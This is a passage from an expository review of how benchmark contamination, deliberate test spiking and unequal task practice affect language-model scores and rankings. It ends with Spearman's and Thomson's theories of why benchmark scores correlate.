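They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples. They then repeated the training from the same starting point, but replaced 500 of the examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the differences between the two versions were:

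| Model | Gain on mysteries with duplicates | Gain on other mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The result for Olmo 3 is less certain than the other two. After five passes, its two versions did equally well on the other mysteries. They differed later partly because the score of the version without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

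The rate was also realistic only for each mystery on its own. Together, the duplicates made up 5% of the training examples, whereas the search had found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's data. The experiment shows that a fairly small number of duplicates can raise scores, but not how much they have raised any particular model's published scores. The gain on mysteries without duplicates also resembles a child's gain from practising a type of question, which is task exposure.

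### When copies make little difference

An earlier experiment found no benefit from contamination. In 2024 the team that built DCLM-Baseline, an open collection of web text for pretraining, searched it for questions from MMLU and from HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage. They removed a question wherever it appeared on a page with at least one of its answer options. A model trained on the cleaned text scored 52.7% on MMLU, and one trained on the original text scored 51.8%. On HellaSwag the scores were 78.4% and 77.9% respectively.

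Copied questions therefore did not explain that model's scores. But the search relied on matching text, so reworded questions would have remained in the data and may have affected the scores.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Up to ten copies had almost no effect on the percentage of correct answers, but scores rose sharply at about 100 copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, models trained on the copies did no better than those trained without them. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect of the copies.

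This looks like pure memorisation, in contrast to the broader gains on MuSR. The largest of these models had about a twentieth as many parameters as Olmo 3, and the models' pretraining data included the problems among a great deal of other text. Olmo 3 was already capable when Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned it on step-by-step solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. These differences may explain why the results diverged, but no experiment has yet separated their effects.

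### Adding test questions on purpose

Developers could measure contamination more directly by deliberately adding test questions to the training data. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, suggest choosing some questions at random, adding them a known number of times, and keeping others out. Because models tend to assign a higher probability to text they have memorised, the developer can compare the two groups after training to estimate how likely it is that any other question was in the data.

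The developer can then correct the model's result on each question:

corrected result = C × P + (1 − C) × actual result

C is the chance that the question was in the training data, and P is the chance that the model would have answered correctly if it had not been there. The actual result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If C is 0.8, P is 0.5 and the model answers correctly, the corrected result is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.6 of a mark.

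A simpler correction is to drop the suspicious questions. That works if contamination is random, but it fails if the hard questions are more likely to have leaked. Suppose a test has 70 easy questions, of which a model could answer 63 without having seen them, and 30 hard ones, of which it could answer 9. Its true score is 72%. If it has memorised all the hard questions, it scores 93%, and dropping them only lowers the score to 90%. To recover the true score, the developer has to estimate how the model would have done on the hard questions if it hadn't memorised them.

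Wei and colleagues tested the method on pairs of models trained in the same way, except that one model in each pair had extra test questions in its training data. The other model's score showed what the first would have scored without contamination. About ten added questions were enough to calibrate the simplest memorisation detector, which has only two adjustable parameters. Estimating P needed much more data. Detection was nearly perfect for questions that appeared 64 times or more, but little better than guessing for those that appeared once.

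Outsiders can't use this method because it requires adding the questions before training. It also leaves some effects of exposure in place. Wei and colleagues treat any benefit to other test questions as real generalisation, so their correction would not remove the 20-point gain on MuSR mysteries that had no duplicates in the training data.

### New and private versions of tests

Researchers outside a company can write new questions that resemble the old ones and compare models' scores on the two sets. In 2024 one group did this for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of some model families fell by up to 13% on the new version. The paper also cites a 2025 rewrite of MMLU, which showed that models had trained on questions from the original.

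Benchmark makers can also keep some questions private. *GIM* (2026) compares results on the public and private halves of a test for 47 model configurations. The configurations ranked in almost the same order on both halves, with a correlation of about 0.97, and none did suspiciously well on the public half. But the test was new, so its public questions probably had little time to reach training data.

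Recent coding tests are less reassuring. According to Epoch AI, the makers of DeepSWE wrote its tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to public software projects, which limits contamination. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran two models on both versions in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The models may have learned too much about the original tasks, but the altered ones may also be harder.

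There is more direct evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro had been exposed to some test material. In Terminal-Bench, a model carries out tasks by typing commands. On 14.3% of these tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned hidden grading rules that were not in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on 1.6%.

New questions in the same style can show whether a model has memorised particular old questions. They are less useful for detecting shallow generalisation, because a model that has improved at MuSR-style mysteries in general would also do well on new ones.

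### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair problems it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes testing GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identification code.

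GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible because their tests required details missing from the instructions. For one problem, the model's written reasoning included information about a setting that programmers had added to a later version of the software. OpenAI concluded that improvements in the score increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark.

Faulty problems were another reason for dropping the benchmark. OpenAI examined 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, later withdrew the recommendation because about 30% of those tasks were also faulty. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that anyone who publishes a ranking should also publish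 checks for leaked questions and a second score on any cleaner subset.

### When contamination changes rankings

Contamination that raises all scores equally doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking changes only if a weaker model gains enough more than a stronger one to overtake it.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared the rankings of 47 older public models on original and reworded questions from ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. Only three of the 188 model-benchmark pairs showed a clear advantage from contamination. The largest was for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, which scored about 16 points higher than expected on the original GSM8K questions.

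The method could detect severe contamination. When Xiao and Cheng added a model deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions, it ranked 17 places lower on the reworded version. In a simulation, the overall ranking changed little until some models had an advantage of about 16 points on half the questions.

But the 47 models ranged from small to very large, and a few points can't reverse the order of two models that are far apart. The leading models are often much closer together. Xiao and Cheng also warn that a developer could escape detection by training on reworded questions, and that their results may not apply to newer models that reason at length.

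A recent case suggests that unequal contamination can matter. Qin and colleagues gave four Chinese models, which had not yet been fine-tuned to follow instructions, questions from 20 benchmarks and let them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write out other questions from the same test, complete with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 85% of the science benchmark OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score, counting every question it had reproduced as wrong:

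| Model | Original average | Average with reproduced questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The correction moved ERNIE from first to last, but it is too harsh because a model could have solved many of the affected questions without having seen them. If each model would have answered two-thirds of those questions correctly anyway, ERNIE and Hy3 would be almost level at the top. Contamination probably accounts for much of ERNIE's five-point lead, but the evidence doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four models.

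Exposure also differs among the best-known models, which supports the second premise. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) estimates that Gemini 3 Pro had been exposed to about 90% of a tax-law test and GPT-4.1 to about 30%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.9% when it answered directly, and GPT-4.1 scored 85.7%. But Gemini 3 Pro is newer and generally more capable, so exposure may explain only part of the difference in scores.

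An experiment can distinguish the effect of seeing test questions from the effect of greater ability. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned versions of one model on different data. The first, trained on 15,000 ordinary examples, averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. The second, trained on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies of every test question, averaged 53.3%. The third, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples and no test questions, averaged 61.2%. The second still beat the third on two of the six benchmarks, so someone who compared them on either of those alone would have chosen the weaker model.

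## Practice at the type of task, and giving every model the same practice

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on questions of the same type as those in the test, without using the test questions themselves. This is task exposure, which Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't regard it as cheating, since a developer who wants a model to answer questions well has good reason to train it on questions and answers. But some developers do it much more than others, which can make comparisons between their models misleading.

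### How the practice gets into training

Model rankings often separate base models, which have had only pretraining, from models that developers have also fine-tuned to follow instructions. By late 2023, base models had often learned from more than ordinary text, despite what the label suggests. Developers reported that they had put instruction data (requests paired with good responses) into the pretraining of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo, and had rewritten some of StableLM 2's pretraining text to look more like question answering.

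Benchmarks can also indirectly shape a model's pretraining data, even if no test question enters it. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams chose the proportions of their training data through extensive trials. In such a trial, a developer trains models on different mixtures of text, tests each model on benchmarks, and adopts the mixture that produces the best scores.

Many benchmarks come with a training set as well as the test set used for scoring, and fine-tuning data may include the training set. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) notes that the Flan fine-tuning data included GSM8K but not MMLU. A model fine-tuned on the Flan data has therefore had practice at GSM8K's type of problem, even if the test problems were not in its training data. The paper also warns that a run of 13 words shared by a training example and a test question does not prove that the question leaked into the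 training data, because both may contain the same stock instruction or mathematical expression.

### Choosing text that resembles test questions

Since 2025 some researchers have openly aimed pretraining data at benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) argues that developers were already doing this indirectly, by adjusting their data until scores rose. The researchers wanted to see what would happen if they targeted benchmarks deliberately.

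They took more than 14,000 questions from ten benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, and converted both the questions and ten million web documents into embeddings. They then ranked the documents by similarity to each question. A document's score depended on its best rank for any question, so it could score highly by closely resembling just one. They trained a simple program to recognise high-scoring documents, ran it over the whole collection, and kept the top 10% of the text.

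To see whether this gave the models broader abilities, they also tested them on 39 other benchmarks, and trained a further model on text that resembled those 39. All the models had seven billion parameters and trained on the same amount of text:

| How the researchers chose the text | Average on the ten benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| A general quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
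| Likeness to the ten benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Likeness to the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Compared with the general filter, choosing text for its likeness to the ten benchmarks raised scores on those ten by 1.7 points but lowered scores on the others by 2.1. Someone who saw only the ten benchmarks would have picked the model that did worst on the rest. Leaked questions can't explain the gain, because in a smaller experiment the average score was almost the same whether or not the researchers removed text that overlapped with the tests.

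Matching the training text to one benchmark at a time had a much larger effect. A model whose training text resembled MMLU questions scored 53.0% on MMLU, while one whose text resembled HellaSwag passages scored 28.7%, not far above guessing. On HellaSwag, the second model scored 61.5% and the first 50.8%. The models were the same size and had trained on equal amounts of text, so the difference came from the choice of text.

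But some of the benefit was general. In the smaller experiment, the average on the original ten benchmarks was 56.0 with unselected text and 60.9 with text chosen for its likeness to the 39 other benchmarks. The improvement was small when the text was chosen to match only a few benchmarks, and it grew steadily as more were included. Practice on a wide enough range of tasks therefore seems to teach something useful on other tasks.

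Other researchers have since tried different measures of similarity. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) describes a method that lists the units in each layer of a network that have the largest effect when it processes a benchmark question, then picks documents that produce similar lists. Small models trained on these documents scored an average of 4.9 points higher across six benchmarks than a model trained on randomly chosen text. *OPUS* (2026) uses the documents most similar to a benchmark's questions to guide the choice of data throughout pretraining.

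A developer can also favour benchmark material by accident. In the neuron experiment, a filter that selected web pages for their educational value raised the MMLU score slightly more than the method aimed at MMLU. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, report that filters meant to find high-quality text tend to score web pages containing leaked test questions very highly. When they selected text for the quality of its language instead, their French-English models did worse on benchmarks than most models of similar size. However, a language model that judged writing samples tended to prefer these models' writing to that of comparable models.

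Practice doesn't always raise scores. Godey and colleagues gave some of their models much more question-and-answer data late in training, including the training sets of several benchmarks, and found no significant improvement.

### The lead of newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked how much of the apparent progress in language models came from practice of this kind. They tested 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because developers began to mention the new practices in their reports around then.

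Newer models are usually trained with more computing power, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. This gives about 8.4 × 10²³ for Llama 2 70B, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, and about 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama 3 8B, which trained on 15 trillion. Although the two models differ greatly in size, they took a similar amount of computing to train, and their scores were close.

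To estimate the lead of newer models over older ones with equal computing, the researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r + ε

- C is the computing used in pretraining. The equation uses its logarithm because accuracy tends to rise by a similar amount each time computing increases tenfold.
- c is a threshold. Below it, the first term is zero and extra computing makes no difference.
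- α is how fast accuracy rises above the threshold.
- N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
- θ is the average lead of the newer models when computing is equal.
- r is the accuracy from guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU.
- ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Suppose α is 0.20 and the threshold is 10²² operations, so c is 22. An older model trained with 10²³ operations would then have an expected MMLU score of 0.20 × (23 − 22) + 0.25, or 45%. The researchers estimated θ at 0.073 for MMLU, so the expected score for a newer model trained with the same number of operations would be about 52%. For GSM8K, they estimated θ at 0.191, which gives newer models a lead of 19 points.

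They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice questions. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems from two existing collections. Afterwards, the estimated difference between newer and older models was only about half a point on each test and was not statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the practice than the newer ones. Many had been guessing on the original tests and improved by ten points or more.

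Moving the dividing date by two months in either direction had little effect on the result. The fine-tuning settings might have suited older models better, so the researchers repeated the MMLU analysis with the best available setting for each newer model. The difference was still about half a point.

They also compared models trained on both English and Chinese text with models trained mainly on English. The bilingual models led by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, but this lead also disappeared once every model had the same practice. Without that adjustment, someone might have concluded that bilingual training made models better at arithmetic.

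The estimate is less precise for GSM8K. In a related analysis, the remaining advantage of newer models was estimated at almost exactly zero on both tests, but with a standard error of 0.9 points on MMLU and 3.2 on GSM8K. The analysis could therefore have missed a real advantage of up to about six points on GSM8K.

### Recreating the lead in older models

If practice explains the newer models' lead, giving older models practice should produce a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of all but the smallest older models on the same practice material. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When the researchers then gave both the copies and the originals further practice, the difference fell to about 0.6 points on each test.

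They also trained a program to tell older models from newer ones using only each model's training compute and test score. It was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K, where guessing gives 50%. After the older models were fine-tuned, its accuracy fell to 52–53% on both tests.

This shows that practice is enough to produce a lead of the right size. It doesn't prove that practice produced the actual lead, because better training text in general might have had the same effect. The next experiment provides stronger evidence, at least for multiple-choice tests.

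### The same questions in a different format

MMLU presents four answers labelled A to D, and the model has to give the right letter. Researchers usually test base models on ARC and HellaSwag with cloze evaluation instead. For a question about which gas plants absorb, they would compare the probability the model assigns to "carbon dioxide" as the next words with the probability it assigns to each of the other answers, and count the most probable as the model's choice. The prompt doesn't list the options, so the model doesn't have to match answers to letters.

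In the cloze format, newer models had no significant lead on ARC or HellaSwag. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as lettered multiple choice, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. After all the models had practised on the multiple-choice questions intended for MMLU, the difference fell to 1.4 points or less.

They also did the reverse with MMLU, changing it from multiple choice to the cloze format. Newer models led by about 7 points on the multiple-choice version but by less than one point on the cloze version, a difference that was not significant. Newer models seem to have known about as much as older models trained with the same amount of computing, but to have been better at picking a letter. Smaller models, for example, tend to have a strong bias towards answering A, whatever the question.

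Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats, so the results suggest that contamination was not the main reason for the lead. They also support the third premise, that exposure raises scores without raising general ability as much. Learning to choose among lettered options helps in an examination but adds little to what a model can do elsewhere.

GSM8K has no lettered options, so this experiment can't explain the much larger lead on that test.

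### How much the adjustment changed

Giving every model the same practice changed the comparison between developers as well as between older and newer models. Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia models trained with similar amounts of computing, and every Pythia model scored no better than guessing on MMLU. Afterwards, all three families improved with computing in much the same way. The makers of Qwen 1.5 had included instruction data in pretraining, while Pythia's training text probably contained little such data. This supports the second premise, that models under comparison differ in exposure.

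The adjustment moved the 56 models by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one model by 16. Xiao and Cheng found that rewording the questions moved no model by more than three places. The two studies used different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but unequal practice may change rankings more than leaked questions do.

Some small models were more capable than their original scores suggested. Before practice, the older models did no better than guessing on MMLU until they reached about 10²² operations of pretraining. After 64,000 practice questions, that threshold was about 20 times lower. Researchers had described abilities that appear past such thresholds as emerging suddenly in large models. On MMLU, much of that suddenness seems to have depended on whether a model could handle the format.

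The adjustment worked less well on five benchmarks that were newer to public rankings. The table shows the difference between newer and older models with equal computing, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR, including murder mysteries | 1.5 | 0.0 |
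| BBH, varied reasoning tasks | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| The hardest problems in MATH | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The lead remained statistically significant on MMLU Pro and MATH. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues thought the practice material might not have suited these tests. Most of the practice questions had four options, while those in MMLU Pro have ten. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options per question, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was not significant. But newer models may also have been better at these harder problems.

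### Equal practice on 24 benchmarks

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned the adjustment into a general method, train-before-test. For each of 24 benchmarks in language understanding, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine, they fine-tuned a separate copy of 61 models on the benchmark's training set. They then tested the 1,464 fine-tuned models on the corresponding test sets and compared the resulting rankings.

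They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of models:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D. The four models form six pairs. The benchmarks put A and B in a different order but put the other five pairs in the same order, so tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

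The average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52 with the models as released and 0.76 after equal practice. If we ignore ties, this means that two benchmarks put on average 76% of pairs of models in the same order before practice and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Even tests of the same subject had often ranked models differently, and unequal practice seems to have been a large part of the reason.

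Showing each model five worked examples in the prompt is a cheaper form of practice. It raised the average tau only to 0.61.

Zhang and colleagues also asked how well a single dimension, or component, could summarise all the scores. One component accounted for 70% of the variance before practice and 86% after. Models pretrained with more computing tended to score higher on this component.

### Does it measure ability or response to fine-tuning?

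A model that responds well to fine-tuning might rank highly on every benchmark after practice, whatever it could do before. The rankings would then agree because they all measured the same response to training. Models do respond differently to fine-tuning. In the earlier study, the standard settings lowered the scores of Qwen 2 and four other models, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used gentler settings for them.

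Zhang and colleagues have evidence against this explanation. They collected text from 2025, which was newer than any of the models, and ranked the models by how well they predicted it before fine-tuning. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. The adjusted scores therefore seem to reflect something the base models already had. For models that developers had tuned to follow instructions, the average tau was only 0.51, possibly because instruction tuning tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

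The choice of benchmarks could have made the method look somewhat better than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out five because more than a fifth of the models, most of them very small, hadn't improved on them with practice.

Model size is a more serious complication. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and nearly any sensible test will put a very large model above a very small one. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size, the rankings agreed much less:

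| Parameters, in billions | Average tau before practice | Average tau after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Equal practice helped in every group, but among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks still agreed on only about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. People often have to choose between models of about the same size, and a single benchmark is still a poor guide to how those models will compare on others. Some of the disagreement is probably measurement error, which matters more when models are close together.

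### Practice can also be teaching

Equal practice may also hide real differences. Suppose one developer trains a model on better mathematical text, and it solves more problems than another model. If researchers then train both on the same 600,000 mathematics problems, the weaker model may learn what it lacked and score about the same, even though the first model knew more mathematics before the practice. Similarly, two pupils might do equally well after a year of algebra lessons although only one could do algebra at the start.

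This matters more for GSM8K than for MMLU. On MMLU, the change of format showed that much of the lead came from handling lettered options. Nobody ran a similar check on GSM8K, and 600,000 problems are enough to teach a good deal of arithmetic as well as the style of the test, so it is unclear how much of the 19-point lead came from real skill. The experiments on choosing text also show that practice on a wide range of tasks can improve results on tasks outside that range.

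Newer models may still have been better in practice. The comparison was between models with equal computing in pretraining, and developers of newer models often used that computing to train a smaller model on more text. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B with about a ninth of the parameters, which makes it much cheaper to run. Someone who wants to use a model without fine-tuning needs the unadjusted score. Zhang and colleagues accept this and describe their method as a measure of a model's potential, to report alongside its ordinary performance.

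### Which practice to give

Adjusted scores depend on the practice material, and good material can be hard to find. The training questions that come with MMLU are mostly reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. Some benchmarks have no training set.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the collection, so a researcher's choice of collection could change the verdict on the model.

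A proposed method needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practises on that question, mainly to learn the form of the task. It then attempts each of the benchmark's own questions many times without seeing the answers, and training rewards the answer it gives most often to each question. If most of its attempts at a problem give the answer 12, for example, training rewards those attempts.

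Wang and Heckel tested whether practising on the test questions, even without the answers, is a form of contamination. They let models practise on half of a test and scored them on both halves. The results were almost the same for the two halves, so the models had not simply adapted to particular questions.

They used the method to compare a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with several versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. The versions' published scores were on average 27 points higher than the original's. After equal practice, that lead almost disappeared, but one version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had trained on the output of a much stronger model, kept a consistent advantage. The method can therefore preserve a real difference, although these experiments involved only small models.

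Like the 1950s proposal to give every eleven-plus candidate a few practice tests, train-before-test relies on diminishing returns from practice.

Giving every model the same practice is hard to do with the leading commercial models, because it requires fine-tuning them, and some companies don't easily let outsiders do that. Zhang and colleagues tested only open models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the earlier study included none larger than 70 billion parameters or newer than mid-2024. Today's leading models have probably all had so much practice at answering questions that the multiple-choice format explains little of the difference between them. Unequal practice at newer kinds of task, such as repairing software, could matter more, but these experiments didn't test for it.

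## Whether correlated benchmark scores show a general ability

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on nearly all the others, which gives people who think benchmarks measure general ability a good reply to the argument from exposure. Training on chemistry textbooks could explain why a model answers chemistry questions well, but it shouldn't help much with law or programming. If exposure helps only with the material a model was trained on, something more general must explain the correlation.

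Charles Spearman reasoned in much the same way about schoolchildren in 1904 and inferred a general factor. Godfrey Thomson, whose Moray House tests later became part of the eleven-plus in many areas, argued for decades that Spearman's conclusion didn't follow. Both arguments apply to language models with few changes.

### Spearman's general factor

When every test in a set correlates positively with every other, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. People's scores on mental tests almost always show one. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), put the average correlation between people's scores on these tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

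Spearman noticed that the sizes of the correlations also followed a rule. He divided each test score into a part that depends on a general factor, which he called G, and a part specific to that test. The loading of a test measures how closely its scores follow G. If the tests have nothing else in common, then:

correlation between two tests = loading of one × loading of the other

Suppose Latin has a loading of 0.9, arithmetic 0.8, memory 0.7 and telling musical notes apart 0.6. The correlations would be:

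| | Latin | Arithmetic | Memory | Musical pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | – | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | – | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Memory | 0.63 | 0.56 | – | 0.42 |
| Musical pitch | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | – |

Latin's correlations with memory and pitch are both 1.125 times those of arithmetic. Spearman checked for this regularity by multiplying correlations in pairs and subtracting one product from the other. Here, 0.63 × 0.48 − 0.54 × 0.56 is exactly zero. He found differences close to zero in real test results and took this as evidence for a single general factor.

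At the 1931 meeting on examinations, Spearman defined G cautiously, as "a score-factor and nothing more". According to the transcript in Deary and colleagues, he then said that it behaved as if it measured a mental energy, or rather a power. He said it played a large part in reasoning and in learning Latin, but a very small part in telling one tone from another. He insisted that G and intelligence were not the same.

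Krakauer distinguishes the general factor as a summary of the correlations from a single capacity that causes them. The table is enough to justify the summary, but to infer the cause, Spearman also had to rule out other ways of producing the same table.

### Thomson's overlapping samples

In 1916 Thomson used dice to show that tests with overlapping ingredients could produce Spearman's pattern without a general factor. He later developed this into a theory that the mind contains many small elements, or "bonds", and that each test draws on a sample of them.

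Suppose there are 1,000 equally useful elements. Each person has about half of them, and having one makes a person no more likely to have any other. Each test draws on 500 elements at random, and a person's score is the number of those 500 that the person has. On average, two such tests share 250 elements. Their correlation is:

shared elements ÷ √(elements in one test × elements in the other) = 250 ÷ √(500 × 500) = 0.5

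The scores therefore correlate about as strongly as real mental tests do, although no single ability helps with everything. The overlap depends on the draw, but with this many elements the correlation is between 0.48 and 0.52 in about four draws out of five.

Tests can also draw on different proportions of the pool. If one test uses a proportion p of the elements and another uses q, their expected correlation is √(p × q). Suppose Latin draws on 81% of the elements, arithmetic on 64%, memory on 49% and musical pitch on 36%. The expected correlation between Latin and arithmetic is then √(0.81 × 0.64), or 0.72, and the other five correlations also match the table above. Spearman's subtraction again gives zero. Spearman complained that Thomson was now calling the pattern almost inevitable, after earlier critics had denied that it occurred.

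Thomson never committed to what the elements were. Some might be inherited and others learned through education. In 1952 he included "pieces of information we have acquired" and "skills we have practiced" among them. On his theory, then, exposure could be one cause of a positive manifold.

Tredoux (2025) objects that Thomson brought general ability back under another name, because if any element can contribute to any test, each one is already a small piece of general ability. This is partly right. In the example, people who have more of the 1,000 elements tend to do better on every test, and the number they have correlates at about 0.71 with each score. But this number is just a count, and people can raise it only by gaining elements, whereas Spearman inferred a single underlying power.

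Tredoux also argues that having the right elements isn't enough to solve a complex problem, because a person must use them in the right order and combine the partial results. An eight-step school arithmetic problem, for example, requires more than knowing how to do each step. Thomson's theory doesn't explain well how people order the steps and combine their results.

Correlations can't settle the dispute between Spearman's and Thomson's theories. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, credit Thomson with realising as early as 1914 that the data did not require Spearman's interpretation. *Measuring mental capacity*, a later comparison, finds that the two theories can't be distinguished statistically, although they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

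*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), an online note on Thomson's theory, suggests checking whether people's scores would lie along a single line once chance errors were removed. They would if one factor were behind all the tests, but they need not under Thomson's theory. However, Spearman allowed each test its own specific ability, which would also move people off the line, so the check could rule out only a stricter theory than his.

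### Skills and texts as the elements

For a language model, the elements could be facts, methods of calculation, turns of phrase and habits such as matching an answer to its letter. A science question might require a model to read a sentence, work out a proportion, recall the name of a gas and choose an option. A law question would also require it to read a sentence and choose an option. A model learns these elements from its training texts, and one text can supply several.

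Thomson's example assumed that having one element does not affect the chance of having another. This is unlikely to be true of models, because a developer who collects more text usually gets more of both chemistry and law. Suppose this makes any two elements correlate at 0.01 across models. Two tests that share 250 of their 500 elements would then correlate at 0.92 instead of 0.5, and even two tests with no elements in common would correlate at 0.83. The correlations are this high because 500 elements in one test and 500 in the other form 250,000 pairs, and the small effects of each pair add up.

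The weak point in the reply to the argument from exposure is therefore its assumption that models gain exposure one subject at a time. Some developers may provide more material in every subject. Leaked test questions can also span several subjects. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could write out most of the questions in a programming benchmark, a science benchmark and an arithmetic benchmark. Leaks on that scale could raise a model's scores in all three fields.

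The reply does defeat a narrower version of the argument, that leaked questions explain the scores, because questions leaked from one benchmark can't explain why a model is strong on dozens of others. The ability can also be real under Thomson's theory, since a model that has learned most of the elements can do many useful things. But the theory leaves open how well the model would do on a task that needed elements missing from its training.

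### What the factor analyses found

Factor analysis finds a few dimensions that could account for the correlations among many tests. Principal component analysis is a similar method that finds the weighted total of the scores with the largest share of their variance. A large share for one dimension is mostly another measure of how strongly the tests correlate. For example, if 12 tests each drew at random on half of Thomson's pool, the first component would account for about 54% of the variance.

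Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from a public ranking on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near copies, so the researchers removed models with very similar results, or with similar names and the same number of parameters, which left 591. They assembled 12 tests from MMLU subjects, GSM8K and two benchmarks of everyday language and common sense. Scores on all the tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73.

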